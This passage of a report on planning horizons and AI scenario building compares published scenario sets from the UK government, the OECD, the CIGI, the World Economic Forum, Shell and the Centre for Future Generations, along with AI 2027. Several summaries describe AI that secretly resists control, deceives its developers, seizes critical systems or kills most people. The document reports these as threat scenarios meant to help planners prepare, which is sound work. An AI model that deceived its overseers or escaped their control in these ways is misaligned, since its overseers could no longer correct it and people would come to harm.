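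| Bank of England's stress tests of major banks | Usually five years | Whether banks could absorb losses and keep lending |
| Bank of England's climate exercise, 2021 | Thirty years | Losses for banks and insurers under three paths for climate policy |

The insurers' one-year rule can capture distant changes, because at the end of the year an insurer must revalue everything it owes, including payments due decades later. If a court ruling this year raised the cost of lifelong care for injured drivers, the insurer would have to recognise the whole expected increase at once. The test captures such a change only if the news arrives within the year and the insurer's model allows for news of that kind. Supervisors also require each insurer to assess its risk and capital over its own business planning period, which is commonly three to five years.

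The thirty-year climate exercise shows that supervisors can look much further ahead when they think a risk warrants it. The Bank of England did not, however, use the results to set capital requirements. That was reasonable, since estimates of losses in 2050 depend heavily on guesses about policy and technology, but it meant that a bank with poor results did not have to raise any money.

### Elections, budgets and risk registers

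A British parliament can last up to five years, and spending plans are shorter. The 2025 Spending Review fixed departments' day-to-day budgets for three years and their investment budgets for four. The European Union negotiates its budget for seven years, so expectations from 2020 shaped spending up to 2027. A minister who spends money now to prevent a disaster in twelve years bears the cost before the next election, while any credit goes to a successor.

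Governments try to correct for this by assessing risks separately from budgets, but these assessments have their own time horizons. The Cabinet Office publishes the National Risk Register, a public version of a classified assessment of emergencies that could strike the UK. The 2017 edition covered the next five years, and the 2020 edition covered two. In 2021 a House of Lords committee on risk planning criticised the government for focusing on the short term, and since 2023 the register has judged the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years. It kept two years for malicious acts such as terrorism, where attackers' intentions and abilities can change quickly.

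A risk appears more likely when it is assessed over a longer period. A flood with a steady 2 per cent chance of happening in any year has a chance of about 4 per cent over two years and nearly 10 per cent over five. The register sorts risks into five bands of likelihood, so extending the period from two years to five would move this flood from the 1 to 5 per cent band to the 5 to 25 per cent band, even though its yearly chance is the same. An official who compares registers from different years could mistake a change of method for a real change in risk. The register concentrates on sudden emergencies, and since 2025 the government has published a separate analysis of slower, "chronic" risks.

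Singapore separates long-range work from the budget more thoroughly. Its government began using scenarios in the defence ministry, extended them to the whole public service in the 1990s, and in 2009 set up the Centre for Strategic Futures, now part of the Prime Minister's Office. National scenarios look up to about twenty years ahead, and ministries use them to prepare their own plans. Other governments can copy the centre more easily than Singapore's political continuity. The same party has governed since 1959, so ministers have more reason than most to expect that they or their colleagues will still be in office when a long-term investment produces results.

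### Long scenarios beside short plans

Companies with long-lived assets often keep a separate set of long-range scenarios. Shell's 2025 energy scenarios, one of which is built around AI, run to 2100. That horizon suits a business whose gas fields and pipelines last for decades and whose customers replace cars, boilers and factories slowly. It also lets Shell follow a change such as the spread of electric vehicles to its end, while a five-year plan would show only a small drop in petrol sales.

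Shell does not run its business on those scenarios. In the cautionary notes to its publications, it says that its operating plan covers three years and its wider outlook ten, and that it updates both every year. It says neither can reflect its target of net-zero emissions by 2050, because that date is outside the planning period. A company can therefore publish scenarios for the end of the century and set a target for 2050 while approving its spending from a much shorter plan.

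Separating the plan from the long scenarios is not necessarily a mistake. Planners need less detail the further ahead they look, and a detailed budget for 2050 would be guesswork. The separation does harm when a decision made now will still bind the company after the plan ends and nobody checks that decision against the long scenarios. For the insurer, that risk applies to signing the lease but not to ordering next year's laptops.

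### Rolling horizons and fixed dates

Planners can also choose between a *rolling horizon* and a *fixed date*. With a rolling horizon, they add a year to the end of the plan each time a year passes, so that it always covers, for example, the next five years. With a fixed date, they plan for a particular year, such as 2030, until that year arrives or they write a new plan.

A rolling horizon is better for keeping a constant amount of notice. If the insurer would need four years to retrain its staff and find a new tenant for its offices, a five-year rolling plan leaves it a year to spare, as long as somebody recognises the problem when it enters the final year. Viability statements and capital tests roll for this reason. But the final year never gets much attention. Planners tend to copy it from the year before with a little growth added, and because the end date keeps moving, nobody has to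 answer for having been wrong about it. A five-year rolling plan also never includes an event that forecasters always place fifteen or more years away, as they long did with human-level AI.

A fixed date is better for targets and for joint work. Ministries, suppliers and charities can all aim at 2030 without agreeing on anything else, and in 2030 they can check how they did. It also helps scenario writers, who need all participants to picture the same year. But a fixed date gives less notice each year. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science published scenarios for AI in 2030, seven years ahead. The set it published in July 2026 had the same end date, less than four years away. Forecasts of AI progress had mostly moved earlier by then, so a nearer date was more defensible than it would have been in 2023. Still, officials who use only the newer set are looking about half as far ahead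 as those who used the older one.

Planners can combine a fixed date with a rolling horizon. Under Britain's Climate Change Act, the government has a fixed target for 2050 and must also set an emissions limit for each five-year period about twelve years before it begins. Parliament approved the limit for 2033 to 2037 in 2021. Whichever party wins the next election will inherit obligations that run well past the following election. The insurer could do something similar with little extra effort. It could keep its rolling five-year strategy and check every spring whether that strategy would leave it with offices it could use or sublet in 2041, when its lease ends.

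## How is a set of scenarios built, and where can the extreme case drop out?

To test a strategy against 2041, the insurer's planners need descriptions of what 2041 might look like. The next fifteen years could go in countless ways, but a board will read only about four or five scenarios. Planners usually choose them using a two-by-two grid or morphological analysis. With either method, a future in which AI does most office work can be left out without anybody arguing that it won't happen.

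### The two-by-two grid

To build a grid, planners list the outside forces that could affect a decision and score each one for importance and uncertainty. The two forces that score highest on both become the axes. Planners then name two contrasting outcomes for each axis and write a story for each of the four resulting combinations.

Suppose the insurer's planners choose the share of claims work that software can do by 2031 and the rules on refusing claims:

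| | A person must review every refusal | Software may refuse claims alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software does a fifth of claims work | Today's company with better tools | Small claims need no staff; the rest change little |
| Software does half of claims work | Fewer clerks, many of them checking refusals | Nearly half the desks are empty |

The company's tail scenario, in which it needs only 300 staff, is not in this grid, although nobody rejected it. The planners ended the axis at half of claims work because they thought that was bold enough. If they had written "nearly all" instead, the bottom right-hand corner would have been the tail scenario.

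The scoring can remove the extreme case even earlier. A participant who is sure that software won't take over claims work gives that force a low score for uncertainty, and so does a participant who is sure that it will. If a workshop is evenly split between the two, the average uncertainty score is low even though the group disagrees sharply. Planners can avoid this by asking each person what share of claims work they expect software to take over and looking at the spread of the answers.

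A group can build a grid in a workshop, and directors can remember its four stories. The method suits decisions that depend on just two factors. It suits AI less well, because capability, adoption, safety and regulation can all change separately.

Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, describe a company that arrived at something close to a grid. In early 2025, Unum Limited, which sells income protection and other employee benefits in Britain, was preparing its strategy for 2030. Its executives mostly expected current trends to continue, with moderate disruption to employment from AI. The paper calls this kind of unexamined expectation a *ghost scenario*. Unum's strategy team tested it with two questions: whether AI would mainly displace jobs or create skilled ones, and how far the government would intervene, especially in the labour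 market. The team ended up with four descriptions of Britain in 2040, the ghost scenario and three alternatives. It chose a date ten years past the end of the strategy to encourage broader thinking.

Starting from the ghost scenario ensures that some stories contradict what managers believe, but only on the assumptions that were listed. The Finnish food company Fazer listed 15 assumptions, many of them about raw materials. It wrote about half a dozen futures, then dropped a few that it judged not distinctive or relevant enough. A company that makes bread and chocolate could easily decide that a scenario of very rapid AI progress isn't relevant enough, even if that progress would change what its customers earn and spend.

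Unum and Fazer both used language models, mostly to save time, but the models could also affect which scenarios the teams kept. Unum's team told a model to act as an expert planner and argue for and against an assumption, which is an easy way to get arguments that nobody in the room would make. Fazer's team asked a model why a draft scenario might not be plausible, and a hesitant group could use the answers as an excuse to drop its most extreme scenario.

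### Morphological analysis

*Morphological analysis* lets planners use more than two uncertainties. They list the possible outcomes of each one, form every combination and remove those whose outcomes don't make sense together. With two outcomes each, two uncertainties give 4 combinations, five give 32 and nine give 512.

Planners can't judge hundreds of scenarios one by one, so they compare outcomes in pairs. Five uncertainties with two possible outcomes each give 32 combinations. They also make ten pairs, each with four combinations of outcomes, so experts make 40 judgements. If they decide that two outcomes can't occur together, they drop every combination containing both. Each ruling applies to a quarter of the original combinations, and four well-chosen rulings can cut the 32 to 13.

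A single doubtful judgment can rule out many scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built a set of AI scenarios from nine yes-or-no factors. Its team ruled out a state-led AI race between the United States and China in any world where AI cannot yet make AI research at least three times faster. This removed 128 of the 512 possible combinations. The judgment is debatable, because governments might race to be the first to get such systems.

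The team also ruled out futures with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse. It acknowledged that these were not unlikely, but thought misuse mattered more to policymakers and wanted to keep the set small. The notation beside this decision describes the opposite combination, with weak safeguards against misuse, presumably by mistake. Readers are unlikely to notice such errors because they mostly see the scenarios that were kept.

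Factors can also drop out before anyone combines them. The team began with 25 and set aside those it considered background causes or consequences of the others. One of these was "discontinuous take-off", in which a developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. The team reasoned that such a jump would matter mostly because it made *misalignment* more likely, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Rapid progress stayed in the set because automated AI research was one of the nine factors. But the method no longer varied how much warning people would get, which is among the most important things for a planner to know.

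### Britain's first set: from 32 combinations to five scenarios

The fullest official example is the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). Officials built the scenarios quickly in 2023 to inform Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed.

Officials and experts first listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: how capable AI would be, who would control access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. Grouping made the problem manageable, but uncertainties in the same group could no longer vary separately. Autonomy and self-improvement, for example, both became parts of "capability".

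For each of the five, officials then defined two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030. The low end for capability was AI that improved gradually and only responded to requests under human supervision. The high end was an early form of AGI that could act without human input, improve itself and set its own goals. Superintelligence, a system that improves itself until it exceeds all humans at all tasks, was beyond the high end, and officials listed it among ten "wildcards" that they considered possible but not likely by 2030. They suggested testing plans against the wildcards as shocks, but gave each only a short paragraph.

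Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties made 32 combinations. Officials tested every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then cut these to five in a vote meant to produce a diverse and interesting set rather than the five most likely futures, which gave extreme cases a better chance. The writers then replaced the simple high and low outcomes with scores from 1 to 5 and wrote a full story for each scenario.

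The methodology chapter does not list the 19 combinations that failed the consistency test or the eight that lost the vote, but other chapters suggest what one of them was. Experts thought that high capability fitted best with tight company control over access, weak safety and low international cooperation. None of the final five scenarios had all four features. Of the two with the top capability score, one had open-source advanced systems and the other scored 4 out of 5 for safety. The missing combination probably passed the consistency test, since the experts had endorsed most of its pairs, so it most likely dropped out during the vote or the writing.

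### What changed in the 2026 edition

That combination returned in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026. The report keeps the five uncertainties with small changes and adds a sixth by separating job losses from adoption. Six uncertainties with two outcomes each would give 64 combinations. The office appears to have reworked the existing five scenarios through research, workshops and peer review instead of screening all 64. If so, a future left out in 2023 could return only if somebody thought to add it back.

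The table pairs each original scenario with its closest successor. The numbers are capability scores.

| Built in 2023 | Closest scenario in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Disappoints (1): systems still make mistakes and need close supervision; investors lose interest | Slow Burn (1): AI writes nearly all code, but progress slows after 2028 and the economy gains little |
| AI "Wild West" (3): many moderately capable systems; fraud and other misuse spread | Open Frontier (1): open models come close to the best; attackers generally outpace defenders |
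| AI Disrupts the Workforce (4): narrow systems automate jobs in some sectors; the public turns against AI | Transformation Economy (3): AI can do most remote work from 2029; unemployment reaches recession levels |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge (5): a company launches a system it calls AGI, and nobody can test it fully | Take-Off (5): AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 and secretly resists control |
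| Unpredictable Advanced AI (5): open-source agents make possible both scientific breakthroughs and severe attacks | Merged into Take-Off |
| No equivalent | Augmented Growth (3): AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and unemployment is stable |

The slowest scenario went out of date fastest. In AI Disappoints, systems still struggled in 2030 with tasks that took several steps. But according to METR figures quoted by the Government Office for Science, the best systems' task time horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in early 2026, so AI had overtaken the scenario more than four years early. The writers therefore changed what the scores mean. A capability score of 1 now describes systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, and an adoption score of 1 still involves widespread use.

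The new minimum may not last long either. In Slow Burn, AI in 2030 is still limited at producing new insights. Yet the mathematical problem that Todd credits AI with solving was solved only three months after the scenarios appeared. Mathematics is unusual because others can check a proof step by step, so AI may still have few new ideas in fields where success is harder to judge. But if the minimum can be called into question after three months, it was not set very low.

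Capabilities that were extreme in the 2023 scenarios moved towards the middle of the range in the 2026 edition. In 2023, the AGI-like system in Knife's Edge had the top capability score and could work on one task for days or weeks. In 2026, systems with a middling score of 3 complete tasks that might take an experienced person a month or longer. The first measure counts the machine's working time and the second a person's, but the direction is clear. In three of the five new scenarios, AI can automate at least most of what a remote worker does. Runaway self-improvement, which defined the superintelligence wildcard in 2023, now drives the Take-Off scenario.

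Both sets of scenarios end in 2030, so the newer one gives less notice. The older set had already lost more than a year of notice when officials published it in April 2025, and each of its scenarios listed turning points in that same year. The 2026 set partly makes up for its shorter view by adding a brief outlook to 2040 for each scenario. In Slow Burn's outlook, slower progress makes it more likely that a later breakthrough will surprise institutions, but an official who reads only as far as 2030 will find the scenario reassuring.

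The writers decided that the five original uncertainties still covered the main questions, but they rewrote every scenario. An organisation with little time for foresight could likewise keep its uncertainties for several years and reset the ends of each axis every year.

Merging the two dangerous scenarios also had a drawback. In the new set, the highest capability score appears only together with an arms race, tightly restricted access and a system that escapes control. The new set has no scenario in which the most advanced AI is free for anyone to download, or in which it stays under control, though the 2023 set had something close to each. An official who expects developers to keep control of their systems might therefore dismiss Take-Off, the only scenario about an economy in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything.

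### Design choices and their costs

The merger happened partly because there were only five places. Keeping the number small makes sense because each scenario adds work. In the stress-testing exercise that officials recommended in 2023, a policy team answers four questions about its policy for every scenario, which makes 20 answers for five scenarios and 40 for ten. The Centre for Future Generations kept to about ten, mainly to avoid overwhelming its readers. Planners who have room for only a few full stories can keep an extreme case as a wildcard instead, but then nobody may use it. The 2023 edition listed superintelligence as one of ten wildcards, along with brain implants and a movement of people opting out of AI, and a busy team could easily have skipped all ten.

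A plausibility test protects the credibility of the set, because a minister who finds one scenario absurd may stop listening to the rest. Officials counted a scenario as plausible if experts generally felt that it could happen by 2030. Experts disagreed about Knife's Edge, which carries a risk of catastrophe. Some thought such outcomes implausible by 2030, while others thought the scenario plausible enough to plan for. Officials included it, and its 2026 successor is more extreme. Requiring full agreement would have excluded Knife's Edge. When a scenario would be very consequential, it seems wiser to ask whether a substantial minority of informed people think it could happen.

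Officials also had to decide how positive the set should be. In 2023 they left out any largely favourable future because they wanted scenarios that would make policymakers uncomfortable. Most experts also told them that reducing the risks would take government action. In 2026 they added Augmented Growth for balance, a scenario in which wages rise and public services improve. This was a sensible correction, because governments need plans for using AI well, and a uniformly gloomy set offers few goals to plan towards. But readers could mistake the new mix of two futures with slow progress, two with continued progress and one with a take-off for a forecast. When the number of scenarios is fixed, each hopeful or moderate one also leaves less room for a second version of the extreme.

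Both sets exclude new policies by the UK government. This makes sense, because a department cannot fairly test a new rule in a story that already contains one. But it weakens the extreme scenario most, because that is where a government would be most likely to act. In Take-Off, British unemployment rises above recession levels and a deceptive AI system gains control of critical systems, without any new policy from London. The first edition admits that it is implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030, and a sceptical reader could reject the whole story for that reason. The 2026 set also applies the rule unevenly. Augmented Growth depends on safety standards shared by the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain. A version of Take-Off in which allies had agreed similar standards in time would have been just as legitimate, and would have given officials an example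 of success to study.

The choice of participants affects all the other choices, since participants judge what is plausible and often vote. The Centre for Future Generations kept people with direct industry affiliations out of its group of 20 experts so that commercial interests would not influence the scenarios. That removed people who profit from high expectations of AI, but also the people most likely to have seen unreleased systems. The British office accepted the conflict of interest, and its reviewers in 2026 included Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, as well as academic economists and computer scientists. Officials from 13 government departments and bodies joined the workshops. They know how slowly large organisations change, which helps them judge adoption but may make them too doubtful about sudden advances in capability. Including both industry insiders and officials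 seems better than excluding either, provided that the organisers record who voted for what. A board should know if most of the support for an extreme scenario comes from people who build AI, whether it treats that support as a warning or as salesmanship.

Users can also drop scenarios after the writers have finished. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set, it assumed high capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extending each further into the future. It reasoned that the important question for the health service is how Britain deploys and governs advanced AI, not whether such AI will exist. This time it was the slow futures that dropped out. If the department plans a service that works only with very capable AI, none of its three scenarios will show what happens to patients when that AI arrives ten years late.

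## What do published scenario sets say about transformative AI?

Governments, companies and research groups have published many sets of AI scenarios since 2023, which planners can use if they have no time to build their own. Of the ten compared below, six include AI that matches or surpasses people at most cognitive work. Those six rarely include estimates of the effects on output or jobs, and the two business sets that give growth figures do not go as far as AGI.

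Two of the government sets come from Canada. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports on a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa hosted by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which advises the prime minister and cabinet. *Foresight on AI* (2026) is by Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight unit. The OECD published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* in February 2026.

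The business sets are Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026), *Unlocking Possibilities* by the consulting firm EY, and *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) by the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting at Davos. The other sets come from independent groups. The Centre for Future Generations published *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* in 2025, the same year *AI 2027* came out. *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), by the German non-profit appliedAI Institute, is a guide for European decision-makers.

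| Set and date | Horizon | Scenarios | Most extreme AI outcome | Probabilities | Signposts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, February 2026 | 2030 | Four, with eight variants | Superintelligence | None | None, but gives evidence for and against each scenario |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026 | 2030 | Five | Superintelligence that nobody can control | None, though they call a stall unlikely | None in the summary |
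| Policy Horizons Canada, February 2026 | Scenes set in 2035 | Four | AI agents and robots throughout daily life | None | Areas of change to watch |
| Government Office for Science, June 2026 | 2030 | Five | AI that outperforms experts and secretly resists control | None | Turning points, in the first edition |
| Shell, January 2026 | 2100 | Three | Faster economic growth | None | None |
| EY, about 2025 | 2030 | Four | AGI, or one company dominating AI | A reader poll | None; questions for executives |
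| World Economic Forum, January 2026 | 2030 | Four | World growth near 10 per cent, or machines doing over half of work tasks | None | Eight indicators, without thresholds |
| appliedAI Institute, August 2026 | 36 months | Three projections | The fastest of three paths for AI capability | Weighs the three projections | Yes, with regular updates |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | About 2030 | Five, with ten endings | Runaway AI progress | None | None |
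| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | About 2030 | One story, two endings | Superintelligence that kills most people | Separate forecasts of key dates | Dated milestones |

The scenario sets that look furthest ahead include some of the least capable AI. Shell's scenarios run to 2100 and the Canadian scenes take place in 2035, but neither set includes anything like the superintelligence that the OECD considers possible by 2030. Shell's planners were studying energy and the Canadians were studying citizens' lives, so both sets treat AI as a cause of change in those areas. The sets that focus on AI itself look about five years ahead and include more extreme outcomes.

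Fewer scenario sets include signposts than extreme outcomes. The exception is the appliedAI Institute, which uses AI tools to monitor signals and news about the speed of progress. Its experts review the results, most recently in August 2026. The institute also publishes rules for when to update its white paper. But it projects capabilities instead of telling full stories about the world, so it loses some of what makes scenarios useful.

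### Governments and international bodies

The OECD's scenarios describe what AI could be able to do in 2030. Its team reviewed evidence up to October 2025, interviewed nine experts and extended past trends. In "Progress Stalls", AI stays near its 2025 level. In "Progress Slows", it can do well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days. In "Progress Continues", it can complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer. In "Progress Accelerates", it matches people in most or all cognitive abilities and can do almost any professional work that doesn't require a body.

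That last scenario already contains AGI, or something very close to it, by most definitions. The OECD uses the term only for a variant, described in a box near the end, in which AI also reaches human level at handling objects and controlling robots. It adds superintelligence as another variant. It labels both "speculative", a word it does not use for the variants of slower scenarios, but concludes that the evidence is too weak to dismiss any of the scenarios or variants.

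The two fastest scenarios both extend trends in task time horizons, and they differ by a small change in one assumption. In Progress Continues, horizons keep doubling at their recent rate, about every seven months for software work. In Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. At the steady rate, a system that starts with a two-hour horizon would reach 512 hours after eight doublings, or 56 months. That is about three months of full-time work. With acceleration, the horizon would double 15 times in the same period and pass 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of work.

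The accelerating doublings take 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.67 and so on. However many there are, they never add up to more than

7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

so the formula gives an infinite horizon in under six years. No one should take the infinity literally. But the first step towards it is a doubling that arrives three weeks early, and estimates of doubling times are not precise enough to rule that out.

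The experts the OECD consulted gave expectations for 2030 that matched the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios. Some also thought human-level AI or superintelligence was plausible by then, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. Task time horizons rose so quickly in early 2026 that if progress stalled now, AI would still be well above the level in Progress Stalls, the lowest scenario.

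The OECD's scenario set contains no figures for output or employment. In a separate 2025 study, OECD economists estimated that AI would add 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the G7 countries over a decade. That estimate did not cover AI that can do almost all professional work, so it does not describe the organisation's AGI scenario.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota used more extreme scenarios. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry discussed five scenarios for 2030, three of which contain superintelligence. In "Hypercompetition", two or more controllable systems compete, with a risk of very fast, AI-driven war. In "Hyperpower", a single controllable system makes global tyranny possible. In "Rogue ASI" (artificial superintelligence), nobody can control the system. The organisers chose the scenarios to bring out neglected security risks, so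 the number that contain superintelligence is not an estimate of its likelihood. But they concluded that governments must prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years, and that it could be only one or two years away.

They also argue that the economy would change a great deal even if AI stopped improving in 2026, because organisations have yet to make full use of existing systems. Their summary lists "rapid growth" as a consequence of that stall and "exponential growth" for the two scenarios with controllable superintelligence, but gives no numbers. The set has no scenario in which AI is roughly as capable as people for several years, though many employers would want one. It moves from advanced AI that falls short of AGI straight to superintelligence. CIGI's *AI-Driven Productivity Scenarios*, written for the G7, fills part of that gap by making AGI one of four futures, alongside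 "flat", American-led and multipolar AI.

Staff from Policy Horizons Canada led two of the discussion groups at the Ottawa workshop, so the unit knew the superintelligence scenarios well. Its own scenarios, published eleven months later, are mostly about ordinary life. They include a school that sends a parent 463 messages about an 11-year-old, landlords' software that rejects a tenant because her brother visits at night to look after her son, and a park sign telling hikers not to rely on AI if they meet a bear.

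In one scene, a letter dated January 2035, a fictional car insurer tells a customer about the settlement of a class action. The company had used faulty AI and customers' biometric data and social relationships to set premiums from 2025 to 2033. The letter is a useful warning about a risk an insurer could run today, but it assumes that in 2035 insurers still sell cover to individual customers much as they do now. These scenes examine the harm that unreliable AI can do, and Policy Horizons Canada covers automation in a separate scenario. The OECD's scenarios would be a better starting point for a planner who needs to think about AI that is reliable and better than people.

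### Faster growth or a different economy

AI can speed up economic growth while people still do most of the work. It can also change the structure of the economy so that output no longer depends much on how many people work. Transformative AI would probably bring both faster growth and this structural change.

Shell's AI scenario, "Surge", is mainly about growth. It first appeared in Shell's *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025), alongside "Archipelagos", in which countries put their own security first, and "Horizon", which works backwards from limiting global warming to 1.5°C. According to the energy commentator Nieboer, in *Surge of Optimism in Shell's Scenario*, the world economy in Surge was about 15 per cent larger by 2060 than in the alternatives, or about 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year over 35 years.

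The gap is wider in the 2026 edition. World output in 2060 reaches $400 trillion in Surge and about $315 trillion in Archipelagos, according to Sustainability Magazine's *Shell's Energy Security Scenarios* (2026). Output in Surge is therefore 27 per cent larger, which requires about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Shell also revised Archipelagos towards slower growth, so the wider gap does not mean its planners now expect more from AI. In Horizon, growth is 2.5 to 3 per cent a year for the rest of the 2020s and just below 2 per cent after that, according to Shell's climate blog (2026).

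These are large sums of money but ordinary growth rates. Forecasters who define transformative AI by a tenfold acceleration mean growth of about 30 per cent a year, and an economy growing that fast would add 27 per cent in eleven months. *Energy Perspectives 2025* (2025), from the Norwegian energy company Equinor, has scenarios that differ mainly in trade, security and climate policy, with growth to 2050 ranging from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent a year. The gap in growth between Shell's fastest and slowest scenarios, which comes from an AI boom, is therefore about as large as the gap that politics produces in Equinor's.

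Shell's method helps explain the modest numbers. *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (Wood, 2025), a set of slides on that year's edition, calculates output as output per worker times the number of workers. AI raises output per worker but displaces some people from work, and the net effect is AI's contribution. The equation is always true, but treating displacement as a loss of output makes sense only if the displaced workers' tasks go undone. If software handles an insurer's claims as well as its staff did, the staff lose income but output doesn't fall.

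Surge does include some structural change. Technology companies become energy producers, their data centres use about 8 per cent of the world's electricity in 2050, and factories make small nuclear reactors and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. But the first nuclear-powered cargo ships do not sail until the late 2040s. Shell's planners observe that new energy technologies have taken 15 to 25 years to become established and another 15 to 25 to spread throughout the system. This history is a good reason for caution about ships and power stations, but a much weaker guide to office work. It would also matter less for energy if AI sped up engineering and construction.

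Shell says in its legal notes that its scenarios should stretch managers to consider "even events that may only be remotely possible". Surge is cautious by that standard. A scenario with AGI in the 2030s would stretch managers further, and more than one forecasting panel considers such a future much more than remotely possible.

Of the business scenario sets, the World Economic Forum's has the most dramatic numbers. Its four scenarios vary the speed of AI progress and the readiness of workers. In "Supercharged Progress", where AI advances fast and workers are ready, world growth is "nearing double digits" by 2030. At 10 per cent growth, the world economy would double in about seven years, compared with about 23 at today's rate of roughly 3 per cent. In "The Age of Displacement", where workers are not ready, technology does more than half of all work tasks, up from 22 per cent in 2025, and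 nearly 90 per cent in the most exposed industries.

This is structural change, in which whole occupations disappear, some companies leave decisions to AI with little or no human oversight, and governments lose tax revenue as mass unemployment spreads. The Forum gives current values for seven of its eight indicators, such as 5 per cent for the unemployment rate and 1.5 per cent for productivity growth, but it shows how each indicator would change only with arrows for direction. The insurer can't tell from these whether to prepare for 7 per cent unemployment or 25.

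The Forum's scenario also has growth reaching nearly 10 per cent while AGI is still approaching. It includes no model of how growth would get that high, and the investment it describes does not look large enough. AI spending in the scenario passes $1.3 trillion in total from 2025 to 2030, but Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2025 alone, most of it for AI.

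The labels on the Forum's grid also make the current trend look extreme, because the only two speeds are "incremental" and "exponential". A time horizon that doubles every seven months is already growing exponentially, and the OECD assumes the same steady doubling in the third of its four scenarios. The Forum's fastest case is therefore, at least in name, the OECD's business-as-usual case. A third speed would have allowed for progress faster than the current trend.

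EY's four scenarios for 2030 contain no figures for growth or jobs. In "Growth", AI improves steadily; in "Constraint", accidents and errors lead to tighter rules; in "Transform", AGI exists; and in "Collapse", one organisation dominates AI and the knowledge industries. The AGI scenario is oddly mild. AI automates even complex work, while people in small, efficient companies concentrate on creativity and strategy. Real AGI could presumably do much of the strategy too, so executives who rely on this scenario might wrongly conclude that AGI threatens other people's jobs but not their own.

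### Investors and central banks

Financial institutions have mostly treated AI as an investment boom that could end badly. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, included an "AI correction" in its 2025 stress test, alongside a debt crisis and a fragmented world economy. In the AI scenario, shares lost about half their value and the fund as a whole lost about 35 per cent. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned of a sharp market correction if investors became less optimistic about AI. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares would take 0.4 percentage points off world growth, and that faster AI adoption could add between 0.1 and 0.8 points a year in the medium term.

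Testing for a crash in technology shares makes sense because investors had put a great deal of money into a few companies, and supervisors can use past crashes to estimate the losses. But AI that succeeds could cause different losses. A standard stress test raises unemployment and cuts share prices together, because that is what happens in recessions. If software took over most office work, unemployment could rise while company profits and share prices also rose. A bank that had passed the test for a crash could then lose money on mortgages to former office workers and on loans secured against empty offices.

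One widely read scenario from outside the official institutions did combine successful AI with a financial crisis. Citrini Research, an American investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* in February 2026 as an imaginary memo from June 2028. In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers cut their spending, unemployment passes 10 per cent, and American shares fall 38 per cent from their peak. Some economists objected that cheaper services would leave other people with more money to spend. The objection is reasonable, but the outcome depends on how quickly prices fall and who receives the savings, which a stress test could examine.

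Central banks have rarely drawn the extreme paths. The best-known exception is a chart in *Advances in AI Will Boost Productivity, Living Standards over Time* (2025), by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, which projects American income per person to 2050. One line continues the historical trend of about 1.9 per cent growth a year, and another rises slightly above it as AI temporarily lifts productivity growth. A third rises almost vertically after a *technological singularity*, in which AI surpasses human intelligence and keeps improving itself. A fourth drops to zero because AI causes human extinction.

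The chart attracted attention because a central bank published it, but it isn't a forecast of either extreme. Wynne and Derr wrote that there was little empirical evidence for giving much weight to either, and they did not estimate losses or suggest that banks prepare. Their statement about evidence is fair as a description of past economic data, though such data could hardly contain evidence of an event that has never happened. The chart's two modest lines are so close together that a bank could plan for both without changing anything.

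### Independent groups

Independent groups risk less by publishing an alarming scenario. The Centre for Future Generations wrote five: "Takeoff", "Arms Race", "Big AI", "Diplomacy" and "Plateau". They differ in who controls advanced AI as well as in how fast it improves, so a planner can compare a world where a few companies hold most of the power with one where governments race or cooperate. The scenarios start from the same recent past and branch into ten endings. This helps users see that the outcome depends on more than the speed of progress, which they could easily miss if the scenarios varied only in AI capability.

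*AI 2027* has a single main story with far more detail. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its programming and then its research, and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. In the "race" ending, the company and the US government continue despite signs that the AI is deceiving them, and in 2030 the AI kills most people with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to AI whose reasoning people can monitor, and a small committee of officials and executives ends up controlling superintelligence.

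*AI 2027* describes a structural change in the economy, in which AI takes over research first and then the design of factories and robots. Industry converts car plants as quickly as it did in the Second World War and produces a million robots a month. Shell's planners have AI raising growth for decades while ships and power stations change slowly, whereas *AI 2027* predicts that superintelligence will shorten such delays. Much of the disagreement about economic effects is over whether permits, mining, construction and testing would slow a very capable AI as much as they slow people.

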